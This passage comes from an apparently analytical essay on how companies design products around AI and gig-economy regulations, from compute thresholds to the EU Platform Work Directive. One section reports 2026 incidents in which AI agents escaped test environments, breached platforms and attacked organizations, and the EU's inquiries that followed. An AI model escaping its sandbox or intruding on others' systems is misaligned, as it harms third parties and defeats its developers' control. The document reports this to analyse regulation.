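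California considered a different solution in a May 2024 draft of SB 1047, which covered any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations would have in 2024. The draft would have applied however the developer reached that level, including through fine-tuning, distillation, expansion or better algorithms. But developers would have had to predict benchmark results before training, and a regulator would have had to dispute those predictions. The final bill went back to counting operations and dollars.

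### Revenue tests and affiliates

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the California Assembly, legislators raised this figure as the bill moved through the legislature, partly in response to opposition. A company will rarely turn away sales to stay under a revenue threshold, so this test is harder to design around than a technical one. The obvious way to try to avoid it is to put the revenue in a different company.

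California's SB 53 (2025) therefore adds the revenue of a developer's *affiliates* to its own. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. Suppose a group earns $30 billion a year from advertising and cloud computing, and moves its AI research into a subsidiary that earns $40 million. The subsidiary would be a small developer on its own, but with affiliates included its revenue is more than $30 billion, even if the group puts holding companies in between.

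This approach only covers companies linked by control. A technology company that finances an AI lab through a minority stake, without controlling it, is not the lab's affiliate. A large company can also direct a lot of work through businesses it doesn't own, as FedEx does with its service providers.

The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would have only the lighter duties until 2028. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a lab that has raised billions and sells nothing could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP without becoming a large developer.

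New York's original RAISE Act would have covered such a lab. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the act applied to companies that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amendment replaced this test with California's revenue test, which is easier to check from a company's accounts but is a weaker indicator of what the company is building.

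A cloud company could stay under a spending threshold by charging its own lab very little for computing time. To prevent this, SB 1047 based the cost on the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as the California Assembly explained. But falling market prices could still bring a model under the threshold. At Clark's estimate of $70–100 million for a 10^26 model, a developer could already have passed the compute threshold in 2024 while staying under the bill's $100 million spending threshold.

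California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The legislature doesn't have to follow the recommendations.

### Whether developers have done this

There seems to be no documented case of a developer keeping a model under a compute threshold to escape regulation. The leading companies have not tried to stay below the European threshold. About 20 models appeared to be over it by the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, and many more were on the way in 2026. For these companies, the lost value (L) in the inequality B > C + L + E would be very large, because they compete to have the most capable model. The burden saved (B) is fairly small, since several of them had already made voluntary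 safety commitments similar to the legal duties.

At the end of 2024, no known model had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Executive Order 14110. This isn't evidence that developers were avoiding the threshold, because the order mainly required reports to the government and leading developers were still working up to that scale.

DeepSeek is the best-known developer to reach frontier abilities with unusually little compute. It had strong reasons to economize unrelated to AI law, since American export limits restricted the chips it could buy and cheaper training helped it compete. Its V3 model also came out more than seven months before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began.

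The same reasoning applies when a company's new model uses less training compute than its predecessor. Better algorithms let developers get more capability from less compute. A smaller model costs less to run, so a company with hundreds of millions of users may save more on inference than it spends on distillation. Developers may also get better returns from fine-tuning and longer reasoning than from a bigger pretraining run. Every technique in the table above would be worth using if compute thresholds didn't exist, so a developer's use of one is almost no evidence that it was trying to stay below a threshold.

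In other industries, the timing or the numbers gave clearer evidence that firms had designed products around a rule. Uber withdrew its features after the law changed, and Nvidia's H20 was 1.3% under a published limit. A similar test for AI would look for *bunching*, an unusual number of models just below 10^25 FLOP and unusually few just above it. Outsiders can't run this test because developers often keep their compute figures private, and a 30% margin of error would blur the pattern.

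The Commission is better able to see how much compute a model used, because providers of general-purpose models have to document their computing resources. The AI Office can ask for this documentation even when a model is below the systemic-risk threshold. The main gap is open-source models, whose providers don't have to keep the documentation until a model crosses the threshold.

Open-source developers may also have the most reason to stay below the threshold. Crossing it ends their exemption and adds the duties on testing, incidents and security. That is a big change for a small company releasing its first large model, but a much smaller one for a company that already has several models above the threshold.

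But a developer that ends up slightly over the threshold can try to avoid the classification by notifying the Commission and arguing that its model isn't among the most advanced. This may be cheaper than redesigning its training. The developer has to prove its claim without relying on its own safety measures, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Still, leading models now use many times more compute, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have a reasonable case.

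## Changing an AI product's stated purpose, human role or release status

Compute thresholds at least give regulators a number to check, but many other triggers in AI law depend on how a company describes its product, how far its staff defer to the software, or whether it has released the model. A company can change these by editing a manual, adding a reviewer or keeping a model in-house, and the software may stay the same.

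### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort possible avoision of the AI Act into three tiers, according to how much of the law a firm would escape. A firm targeting the Act's *scope* arranges its product so that none of the duties apply. A firm targeting an *exemption* fits its product into a carve-out, such as the ones for scientific research and open-source software. A firm targeting a *category* accepts that the Act applies but seeks a category with lighter duties, for instance by claiming to be a deployer instead of a provider. It could also test selectively, choosing tests that make its model look less capable.

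Their examples are mostly predictions, supported by precedents of varying quality from other fields. They describe seed producers using radiation and chemicals to create crops that the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms didn't cover. This is a weak example of firms avoiding a law, because plant breeders had used those methods for decades before the rules existed and EU lawmakers deliberately exempted the methods.

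International whaling rules allow countries to kill whales for research, and Japan killed about 330 a year on that basis. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic program didn't qualify, because its design, including the number of whales Japan planned to kill, was not reasonable for its stated research aims. If an AI company claimed to be doing research, courts would likewise have to compare its stated purpose with its practice.

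Some predictions about scope look doubtful. One is that a system that only gives advice might fall outside the Act because a person makes the final decision, so the system lacks autonomy. But the Act's definition of an AI system explicitly includes systems that produce "recommendations".

A firm could also keep the system abroad. A company in Ohio might use AI to rank applicants for a job in Berlin, have an American recruiter choose from the list, and argue that only the recruiter's decision reached Europe. The EU AI Act covers foreign systems whose output is meant for use in the EU, partly to prevent circumvention, according to its preamble. The company's argument would probably fail if the recruiter just forwarded the top name, but it gets stronger the more the recruiter contributes.

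### Human judgment in New York City hiring

New York City already has a law whose coverage depends partly on how much a person contributes to a decision. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if an employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The employer must have the tool independently audited for race and sex bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

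The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its rule, which took effect on July 5, 2023 according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), narrowed the definition to three situations:

- the employer relies on the tool's output and considers nothing else
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions

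The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2022), a digital rights group, objected that the proposed rule was narrower than the statute. The proposal covered tools that "overrule or modify" other conclusions, and the final version narrowed this further by dropping "modify". The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* that employers using a tool in a way the rule does not list appear to need no audit.

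Suppose an employer bases its hiring decisions 40% on a résumé-scoring tool, 30% on interviews and 30% on references. It must have the tool audited. If it changes the weights to 33% for the tool, 34% for interviews and 33% for references, it doesn't need an audit, although the software is the same and the score still accounts for about a third of the result. The change costs almost nothing, and applicants can't see it.

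Employers should find it harder to claim that people make the decisions in early screening. If software ranks 2,000 applications and recruiters open only the top 100, the score alone has eliminated 1,900 people. But the employer can reply that its recruiters are free to open any application. That option might still decide the legal category even if recruiters hardly ever use it, as with the memory game that Pennsylvania's gamblers ignored.

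### Why missing audits prove little

*Null Compliance* (2024) measured how many employers followed the law in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with job openings in the city at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

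These figures don't give a rate of non-compliance. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might have decided that its tool is out of scope, or might have done an audit and kept the results private. The researchers call this *null compliance*, because an outsider can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Their search also missed notices that employers sent only to applicants, and their sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates.

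Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. If that is accurate, the company had genuinely left the regulated category, because no software scored its New York applicants. Most of the others could also have been right, but outsiders could not check.

The law sets no pass mark, but it makes employers publish numbers that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use. Avoiding that is probably a bigger reason to stay out of scope than avoiding the audit fee. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from each group. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

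Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The tools may be fair, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost far more, so an employer with bad results may find it cheaper to break the publication rule, and cheaper still to decide the rule doesn't apply.

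The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% never reached the department.

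Checking published audits more carefully would miss employers that published nothing. The department has agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate, which could show how much weight employers give a score. But it relies mostly on complaints, and rejected applicants usually don't know whether software was involved.

Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed policies with an even narrower trigger, which would cover AI only when it is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Under that wording, an employer could give an AI score more weight than any other factor and still argue that a manager controlled the decision.

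### Minor tasks and the profiling backstop

The AI Act gives less weight to the human role. It lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, access to essential services, and law enforcement. The list includes tools that providers intend for selecting job applicants. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement has no effect on this classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and it would be strange if providing that oversight exempted a system from the requirement.

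The human role does matter under Article 6(3), which takes a listed system out of the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm and only does one of four kinds of work. In hiring and teaching, they might look like this:

| Permitted work | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Copying details from CVs into a table |
| Improving a finished piece of human work | Correcting the grammar of a recruiter's report |
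| Finding patterns in past decisions, without replacing human review | Showing that a teacher marked one class unusually harshly |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating applicants' documents |

Despite this exception, a listed system is always high-risk if it *profiles* people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things about them, such as their likely performance at work. A tool that scores job applicants does this, so the employer in the New York example could reduce the score's weight to 33%, or even 5%, without changing the tool's category in Europe.

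A provider might respond by splitting the product. One module could extract information from CVs, another could organize it and a third could compare it with the job description, and the provider could call the first two procedural. According to the compliance software company Enzai, the draft guidelines treat such a combination as "a single AI system". A module that would qualify for the exception on its own loses it if the combined system influences key aspects of the decision. Enzai adds that some companies had been building towards this workaround. This is one of the few reports of actual avoidance planning under the Act, but Enzai has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

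Providers judge for themselves whether the exception applies, as employers do in New York, but they must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database. In its 2025 package of amendments, the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty, but the European Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form. The database should show regulators which providers are claiming the exception, but it won't include providers that decide their product has no high-risk purpose, because they have nothing to register.

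### A general assistant sold to schools

Yew and colleagues use education to show how a provider could reach that conclusion. A company that sells software for grading students has a high-risk system. A company that sells schools a general assistant, listing education as one of many uses, might argue that its system is not high-risk, even if teachers use it to grade essays. Yew and colleagues suggest this may already be happening, citing an Anthropic page about AI in education.

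Their account presents the choice as one between a high-risk system and a general-purpose model, which has lighter duties. But a school that licenses a chatbot receives a system, whatever model runs it, so the provider can't rely on that distinction alone. In education, the Act's list covers only admissions, the evaluation of learning outcomes, decisions about what level of education someone should receive, and the detection of cheating in tests. An assistant that helps a teacher write a worksheet isn't high-risk, however the provider describes it.

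The argument about purpose is more serious, although under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) the provider must still exclude high-risk uses. The law firm Gowling WLG notes that a provider's stated purpose must be the same in all its materials. Secure Privacy, another compliance software vendor, concludes that a disclaimer in the terms of service fails if the company's marketing invites the excluded use. For example, a provider could not forbid grading in its terms of service and also advertise that its assistant grades a whole class's work in five minutes.

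A more careful provider could forbid grading with its assistant, never advertise that use, and still sell the assistant to schools where teachers grade with it. The lost value (L) is close to zero because the exclusion is only words. L would be much higher if the assistant had to refuse to give marks. The school could also bear the consequences of a purely verbal exclusion, because an organization that puts a system to a new, high-risk use may become its provider, and few schools could write the technical documentation for a large language model.

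None of this has been tested, because the postponed high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest. A vague product description written today could equally be preparation for the law or ordinary marketing. Evidence about Article 6(3) will therefore consist of predictions and draft guidance for at least another year, and court rulings will take longer.

The delay also gives companies a reason to launch early. The Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the deadline only if their design later changes significantly, though separate rules apply to systems that public authorities use. A provider that releases a grading tool in November 2027 and makes only small changes afterwards could avoid the duties for years. If many companies launch products that autumn and then stop redesigning them, that would be better evidence of avoidance than any available now.

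### What counts as a companion chatbot

Companion chatbot laws already in force also depend partly on purpose. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers a chatbot that gives humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Its operator must tell users they are talking to AI if they could reasonably think otherwise, and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

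SB 243 leaves out three kinds of product:

- Bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity, research or technical help.
- Video game characters that stick to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit topics.
- Voice-controlled speakers that don't sustain a relationship or tend to provoke emotional responses.

The exclusion for game characters is the hardest to claim falsely, because the developer has to build a character that can't hold the risky conversations. The exclusion for productivity tools is limited by the word "only", so an office assistant that people also confide in arguably falls outside it.

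New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, is easier to design around. It covers a system that simulates a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalize later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A developer that stopped its chatbot from asking those questions could argue that one of the three elements was missing, as sweepstakes casinos did with payment. New York also excludes systems that a company has "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general assistant with a good memory and a warm manner could therefore be a companion chatbot in California but not in New York.

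There seems to be no documented case of a developer removing memory or personality from a chatbot to escape either definition. The clearest product change came from Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. About two weeks after the governor signed SB 243, the company announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its bots, the situation that California's strictest duties address. But families had sued the company over the deaths of teenagers, and regulators were asking questions, so it probably would have acted without the law. The change also reduced the risk to children, provided that the company could tell which users were children.

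SB 243 is weaker on that last point. Its extra duties apply to users the operator *knows* are minors, so a company that never checks ages has fewer duties than one that does.

### Research and open-source exemptions

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This exemption doesn't clearly exclude corporate research, and Yew and colleagues expect firms to label commercial projects as research. A company could use the exemption to hire scarce researchers, collect patents and refine a product, then give it up once the product was ready to sell. Datasets and models from the exempt project might also end up in other products untracked.

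The word "sole" limits this strategy, since a company that charges customers for a model can hardly claim that research is its only purpose. A company that uses the strategy mostly gains time. A small startup that needs sales would lose too much by waiting, but a large company can afford to keep a model in the laboratory for a year.

The EU AI Act exempts open-source AI *systems* unless they are high-risk, do something the Act bans, or need a transparency notice, as chatbots and deepfake generators do. It also exempts open-source general-purpose *models* below the systemic-risk threshold from the technical documentation requirements, but their providers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

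Yew and colleagues warn of "open-washing", in which a company calls a model open while restricting its license, withholding documentation or making users sign up for access. The Commission's 2025 guidelines have since dealt with much of this. Under them, a license doesn't count as open-source if it allows only research or non-commercial use or restricts companies above a certain number of users. Meta's license for its Llama models requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so Llama probably doesn't qualify, even though Meta has called it open source.

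The guidelines don't address a model that is freely available but so large that few organizations can afford to run it. Still, the exemption alone is a poor reason to publish a model. It saves some paperwork, but publishing lets competitors copy the model and can't be undone. A company that publishes its model probably has other motives, such as getting outside developers to build on its technology.

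### Limited previews and internal use

A company can also delay its duties by delaying the release. The AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under EU product law, supplying a product to one business customer can count as placing it on the market, even if the product is free. A preview for ten European banks would therefore probably trigger the duties, while one for ten American banks might not.

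California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to a third party, but access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. That exception is sensible, because otherwise a developer would have to publish the report before outside testers could help write it. But a company could delay its report by calling a long commercial trial an evaluation.

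The best-known limited preview was Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities that the company at first shared only with selected organizations. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic turned down a meeting about the model with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. The Next Web reported that Anthropic agreed in June to share the model, after the EU had sought access for months.

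Anthropic's restricted release is weak evidence of avoidance, because limiting access to a powerful hacking tool has an obvious safety justification and the Commission couldn't have enforced the Act before August 2 even if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. It does show how little a regulator can learn about a model when the developer controls who sees it.

A company might keep its best model unreleased and use it only to write code, do research or train smaller models for sale. According to the Act's preamble, the duties for general-purpose models don't apply to purely internal use, as long as the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. But according to the next sentence, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A preamble guides judges but can't create duties by itself, so a company with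 an unreleased frontier model could still contest those obligations.

SB 53 gives developers less room to avoid regulation by changing a model's release status, because a developer's status under the law depends on training and not on release. Large frontier developers must also assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally and send summaries of those assessments to the state.

### The EU's inquiries into escaped agents

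Several AI agents left their test environments in 2026, making the status of unreleased models a practical question. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it took to be part of the exercise.

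Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by July 31. Its powers over general-purpose models began two days later. The duties for the most advanced models cover risks such as loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both had volunteered documents, but that the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and then sent formal requests for information.

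Lawyers quickly raised the AI Act's research exemption. The Act exempts scientific research, as well as any research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Both breaches happened during tests. On this reading, a company has no duties to the public under the Act for what an unreleased model does in the laboratory, although other laws, such as those on computer crime, still apply.

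The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act partly supports this view, because the duty to notify the Commission about a model that will cross the compute threshold can arise during training, long before release. The Commission also said that OpenAI failed to file a required report about a May incident, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. That report could be required only if the Act covers some accidents during testing.

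The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in "real world conditions", which the Act defines as trials of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. This exception seems to describe planned field trials, so it fits accidents badly. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is operating in the real world, but nobody at these companies intended it to do that.

Much depends on whether the duties attach to each model or to the company. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in Europe, so they are already providers. If their duties include having safe testing practices in general, the Commission doesn't need to show that it can regulate an unreleased model. If the duty to reduce a model's risks begins only when that model reaches the market, the companies have a strong defense. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that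 there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation, built around events such as placing something on the market.

The Commission's strongest remedies, orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, also have little effect on a model that no customer uses. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut the model down and switched to another. A fine of up to 3% of the company's yearly sales would still work.

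No formal investigation was open as of December 6, 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would avoid the question of release.

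Nothing suggests that either company ran its tests to escape the AI Act. Regulators want developers to test for dangerous abilities, and a rule that punished every accident could lead companies to test less or keep quiet about the results. But if the companies' best defense succeeds, a developer could lawfully run its most capable model internally for months, and the Act's risk duties would not apply until a launch date that the developer chooses.

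## Drafting approaches that have been tested by avoidance

Firms have spent years testing some ways of writing a category rule but have barely tested others. The table compares seven, including two from EU laws. The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, and the Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on the largest online services.

| Wording | Where governments tried it | How firms responded | Result | Side cost |
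|---|---|---|---|---|
| A definition that covers the favored feature either way | Pennsylvania slot machines, 2017 | Pace-O-Matic argued that the law left out unlicensed firms | The state won in 2026 | The definition may cover family arcades |
| A presumption with several conditions | California's ABC test, 2018 | Uber redesigned its app, then won an exemption from voters | Judges were unmoved by the redesign, but the exemption stands | The test covers many real freelancers |
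| A presumption with one test of control | Spain, 2021; EU, 2026 | Glovo changed its app, and Uber Eats subcontracted | Glovo gave in after three years; too early to tell for the EU | Someone has to bring each case |
| A test of what people actually do | British worker law; North Carolina sweepstakes law | Deliveroo gave riders a real right to send a substitute; game makers added skill features | Uber and the game makers lost, and Deliveroo won | Firms learn their category late |
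| Anti-circumvention and aggregation clauses | Digital Markets Act, 2022; California's SB 53, 2025 | Apple argued that versions of one product were separate services | Apple lost, but on the definition | Narrow clauses require proof of motive, and broad ones catch ordinary business |
| Designation by name | Nvidia's H20, 2025; Apple's iPadOS, 2024 | Nvidia absorbed a $4.5 billion charge | Both products came under the rules despite missing the published numbers | The outcome can depend on who holds office |
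| Regular updating | US chip rules, 2022–2026 | Nvidia built new chips under the new limits | Each update caught old chips and gave Nvidia a new target | Firms lose money on products that were legal when they designed them |

The comparison is rough because firms fight hardest against the laws that cost them most, so a law that nobody tries to avoid may be well drafted or just cheap to obey. Uber and its allies, for example, took the issue to voters because they could not meet the ABC test.

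### Making the favored feature irrelevant

When a law exempts games of skill, manufacturers add an element of skill to their machines, as they did in North Carolina. Pennsylvania removed that incentive by covering machines that pay out through skill, chance or both.

Drafters can make a distinction that firms rely on legally irrelevant, but they must know which distinction firms will use, so the technique suits a second attempt at a law better than a first. Companies had relied on calling their workers self-employed, so the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers anyone who does platform work, whatever the parties call their contractual relationship.

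A court read Pennsylvania's law as covering only license holders, so the definition also needs a clause on who must obey the law. A more explicit sentence might have prevented that reading: "This Act applies to everyone who makes, supplies or operates a slot machine, whether or not they hold, have sought or could obtain a license." The words "or could obtain" address the dissenting justice's view that a firm could not need a license that the state would never give it.

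The EU's Platform Work Directive explicitly covers platform work performed in the EU, regardless of where the platform has its headquarters or which country's law would otherwise govern. A company that delivers food in Milan can't avoid the directive by moving its headquarters abroad, because the work is still done in Milan.

A definition written this way still has its own triggers. A platform comes under the directive only if it uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A company could avoid that by replacing the software with human dispatchers, but the definition includes systems that only support such monitoring, so the company would have to give up most of its app. The directive also excludes services whose primary purpose is to share assets. A ride-hailing company that leased cars to its drivers might therefore call itself a car rental business, although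 its passengers would still be paying for rides.

### Presumptions with several conditions

An operator can avoid an ordinary gambling definition by removing one element, while a firm facing a test like California's has to prove every condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would cost an operator $1 million to remove the payment from a game, $3 million to remove the chance and $20 million to remove the prize. Under the ordinary definition, the operator could remove only the payment and spend $1 million. If the law presumed gambling unless the operator proved that the game had no payment, no chance and no prize, leaving the category would cost $24 million.

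Each added condition makes avoidance harder, but for the same reason it also brings in more harmless products. Under that second law, a pinball table with no prize would count as gambling because it takes money and involves some luck. California's condition B, which stopped Uber, also covered guest drummers and freelance writers.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Commission proposed the directive in December 2021. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and the Commission estimates that companies wrongly classify one in five platform workers as self-employed.

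The directive's main tool is a rebuttable presumption of employment, which works in this order:

1. A worker starts a case, or a public authority does so because it suspects that the worker is wrongly classified. National law may also let a union start one.
2. The worker or the authority points to facts suggesting that the platform directs and controls the work.
3. The court or agency presumes that the worker is an employee.
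4. The platform has to prove that the relationship is not employment under national law.

Earlier drafts of the platform work directive would have created one presumption of employment for the whole EU. In January 2024 the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) still used a list of "indicators" of employment. The final text requires each country to create a presumption that matches its own concept of employment, as Global Workplace Law & Policy's *Implementing the presumption of employment of the platform work directive* (2025) explains.

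A fixed list would have been easier for platforms to design around, one feature at a time. But separate national tests also help them, because an app can follow different rules in each country, just as Uber's followed different rules in California.

The directive shifts the burden of proof to the firm, but the firm has less to prove than under California's ABC test. The outcome depends only on direction and control, which is roughly the test's condition A. The directive has no equivalent of condition B, under which the firm must show that the work is outside its usual business. A platform that lets its couriers set fees and refuse jobs, as Glovo did in Spain, might still rebut the presumption.

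The presumption is also limited for contracts that were already running on December 2, 2026. It covers them only from that date, so a courier who started in 2022 can't use it to claim earlier wages. It does not apply to tax, criminal or social security cases unless a country chooses to extend it. Yet the Commission estimates that misclassification costs the public up to €4 billion a year, all of it in unpaid taxes and social contributions. Spain is seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines, and a country that doesn't extend the presumption would have to pursue a similar claim without it.

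A separate article covers platforms that subcontract. Countries must give couriers who work for an intermediary the same protection under the directive as those who contract with the platform directly. They must set up mechanisms for this, including making both firms liable "where appropriate", which leaves countries wide discretion.

Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, favors a simpler rule for food delivery that would require platforms to employ their couriers directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports this ban on subcontracted labor. The ban would leave no subcontractor to take on the employer's duties, but it would also stop a platform from hiring an independent courier company that treats its staff well.

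National governments had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on the news site EUobserver. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans.

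Eight governments, including Germany's and Denmark's, had not published a draft by December 1. France's labor minister had said the country would be late. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

A platform doesn't need to redesign anything in a country that hasn't passed the law. *Zero for 27* (2026), a commentary from Thoughts of European, argues that governments late to pass it in effect hold a veto over a decision they helped make. None of them voted against the directive in October 2024, and only Germany abstained. The EU's top court can fine late governments, but it fined Germany only €34 million, or about 40 cents per resident, for its delay on a whistleblower directive.

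Delay may not be the only problem, since unions warn that some governments plan to use the new legislation to weaken existing labor law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The presumption is only days old, so nobody knows yet how often platforms will rebut it.

### Judging by what people actually do

Several firms have escaped a category by giving people an option that few of them used, such as Pennsylvania's memory game. Lawmakers can respond by telling courts to look at what happens in practice. The Platform Work Directive requires courts and agencies to decide a worker's status primarily from how the work is actually done, including how the platform's software organizes it.

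A company can penalize people for using a right they have on paper. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing about Human Rights Watch research, report that drivers in about a dozen countries accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. Deliveroo's couriers could skip a shift, but in 2020 a court in Bologna found that the company's system then reduced their access to shifts, even if they had been sick or on strike.

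Applying such a test takes evidence that the company usually holds. The directive therefore requires platforms to disclose the main factors in their automated decisions and how much each one counts. An inspector could use that information to check whether refusing one job makes a worker less likely to be offered the next.

Courts still have to decide how much use is enough. Deliveroo won because a few riders did send substitutes, while a North Carolina sweepstakes operator lost partly because most players never got far in its memory game. A statute could set a threshold, for example by counting a skill feature only if players used it to recover at least 20% of their losing bets. At the 105% refund that Pennsylvania's machine offered, the operator would have to give back at least $21 of every $100 lost, so the feature would no longer be free to add. An operator could hire people to play the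 memory game and take back their refunds, but that would be evasion, and payroll records might reveal it.

The Pennsylvania trial judge objected that a manufacturer doesn't control how people play. That objection is weaker when the manufacturer can see usage figures and change the design, as most software companies can. A stronger objection is that a firm knows what its product does at launch but learns how people use it only later, when it may already owe penalties. A grace period would help, though it would also let firms collect revenue during it.

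### The Digital Markets Act and Apple's three browsers

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) places duties on *gatekeepers*, large companies whose services other businesses need to reach customers. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets all of these thresholds:

- It has had an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it provides the same service in at least three EU countries.
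- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- The service has met those user numbers in each of the last three years.

A company with 60 million users could try to split its service into three with 20 million each. Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, bans dividing a service by "contractual, commercial, technical or any other means" to get around the thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that does this as a gatekeeper, and can demand information when it suspects a split. According to the Council of the EU, lawmakers extended the anti-circumvention rules to the designation stage during the negotiations.

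Apple made an argument of this kind in August 2023, when it told the Commission that Safari was "three distinct web browsers", one each for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, as MacRumors' *Apple Argued Safari Is Three Different Browsers to Avoid Regulation* (2023) reported. Apple argued that the versions have different interfaces and features and that people use them differently.

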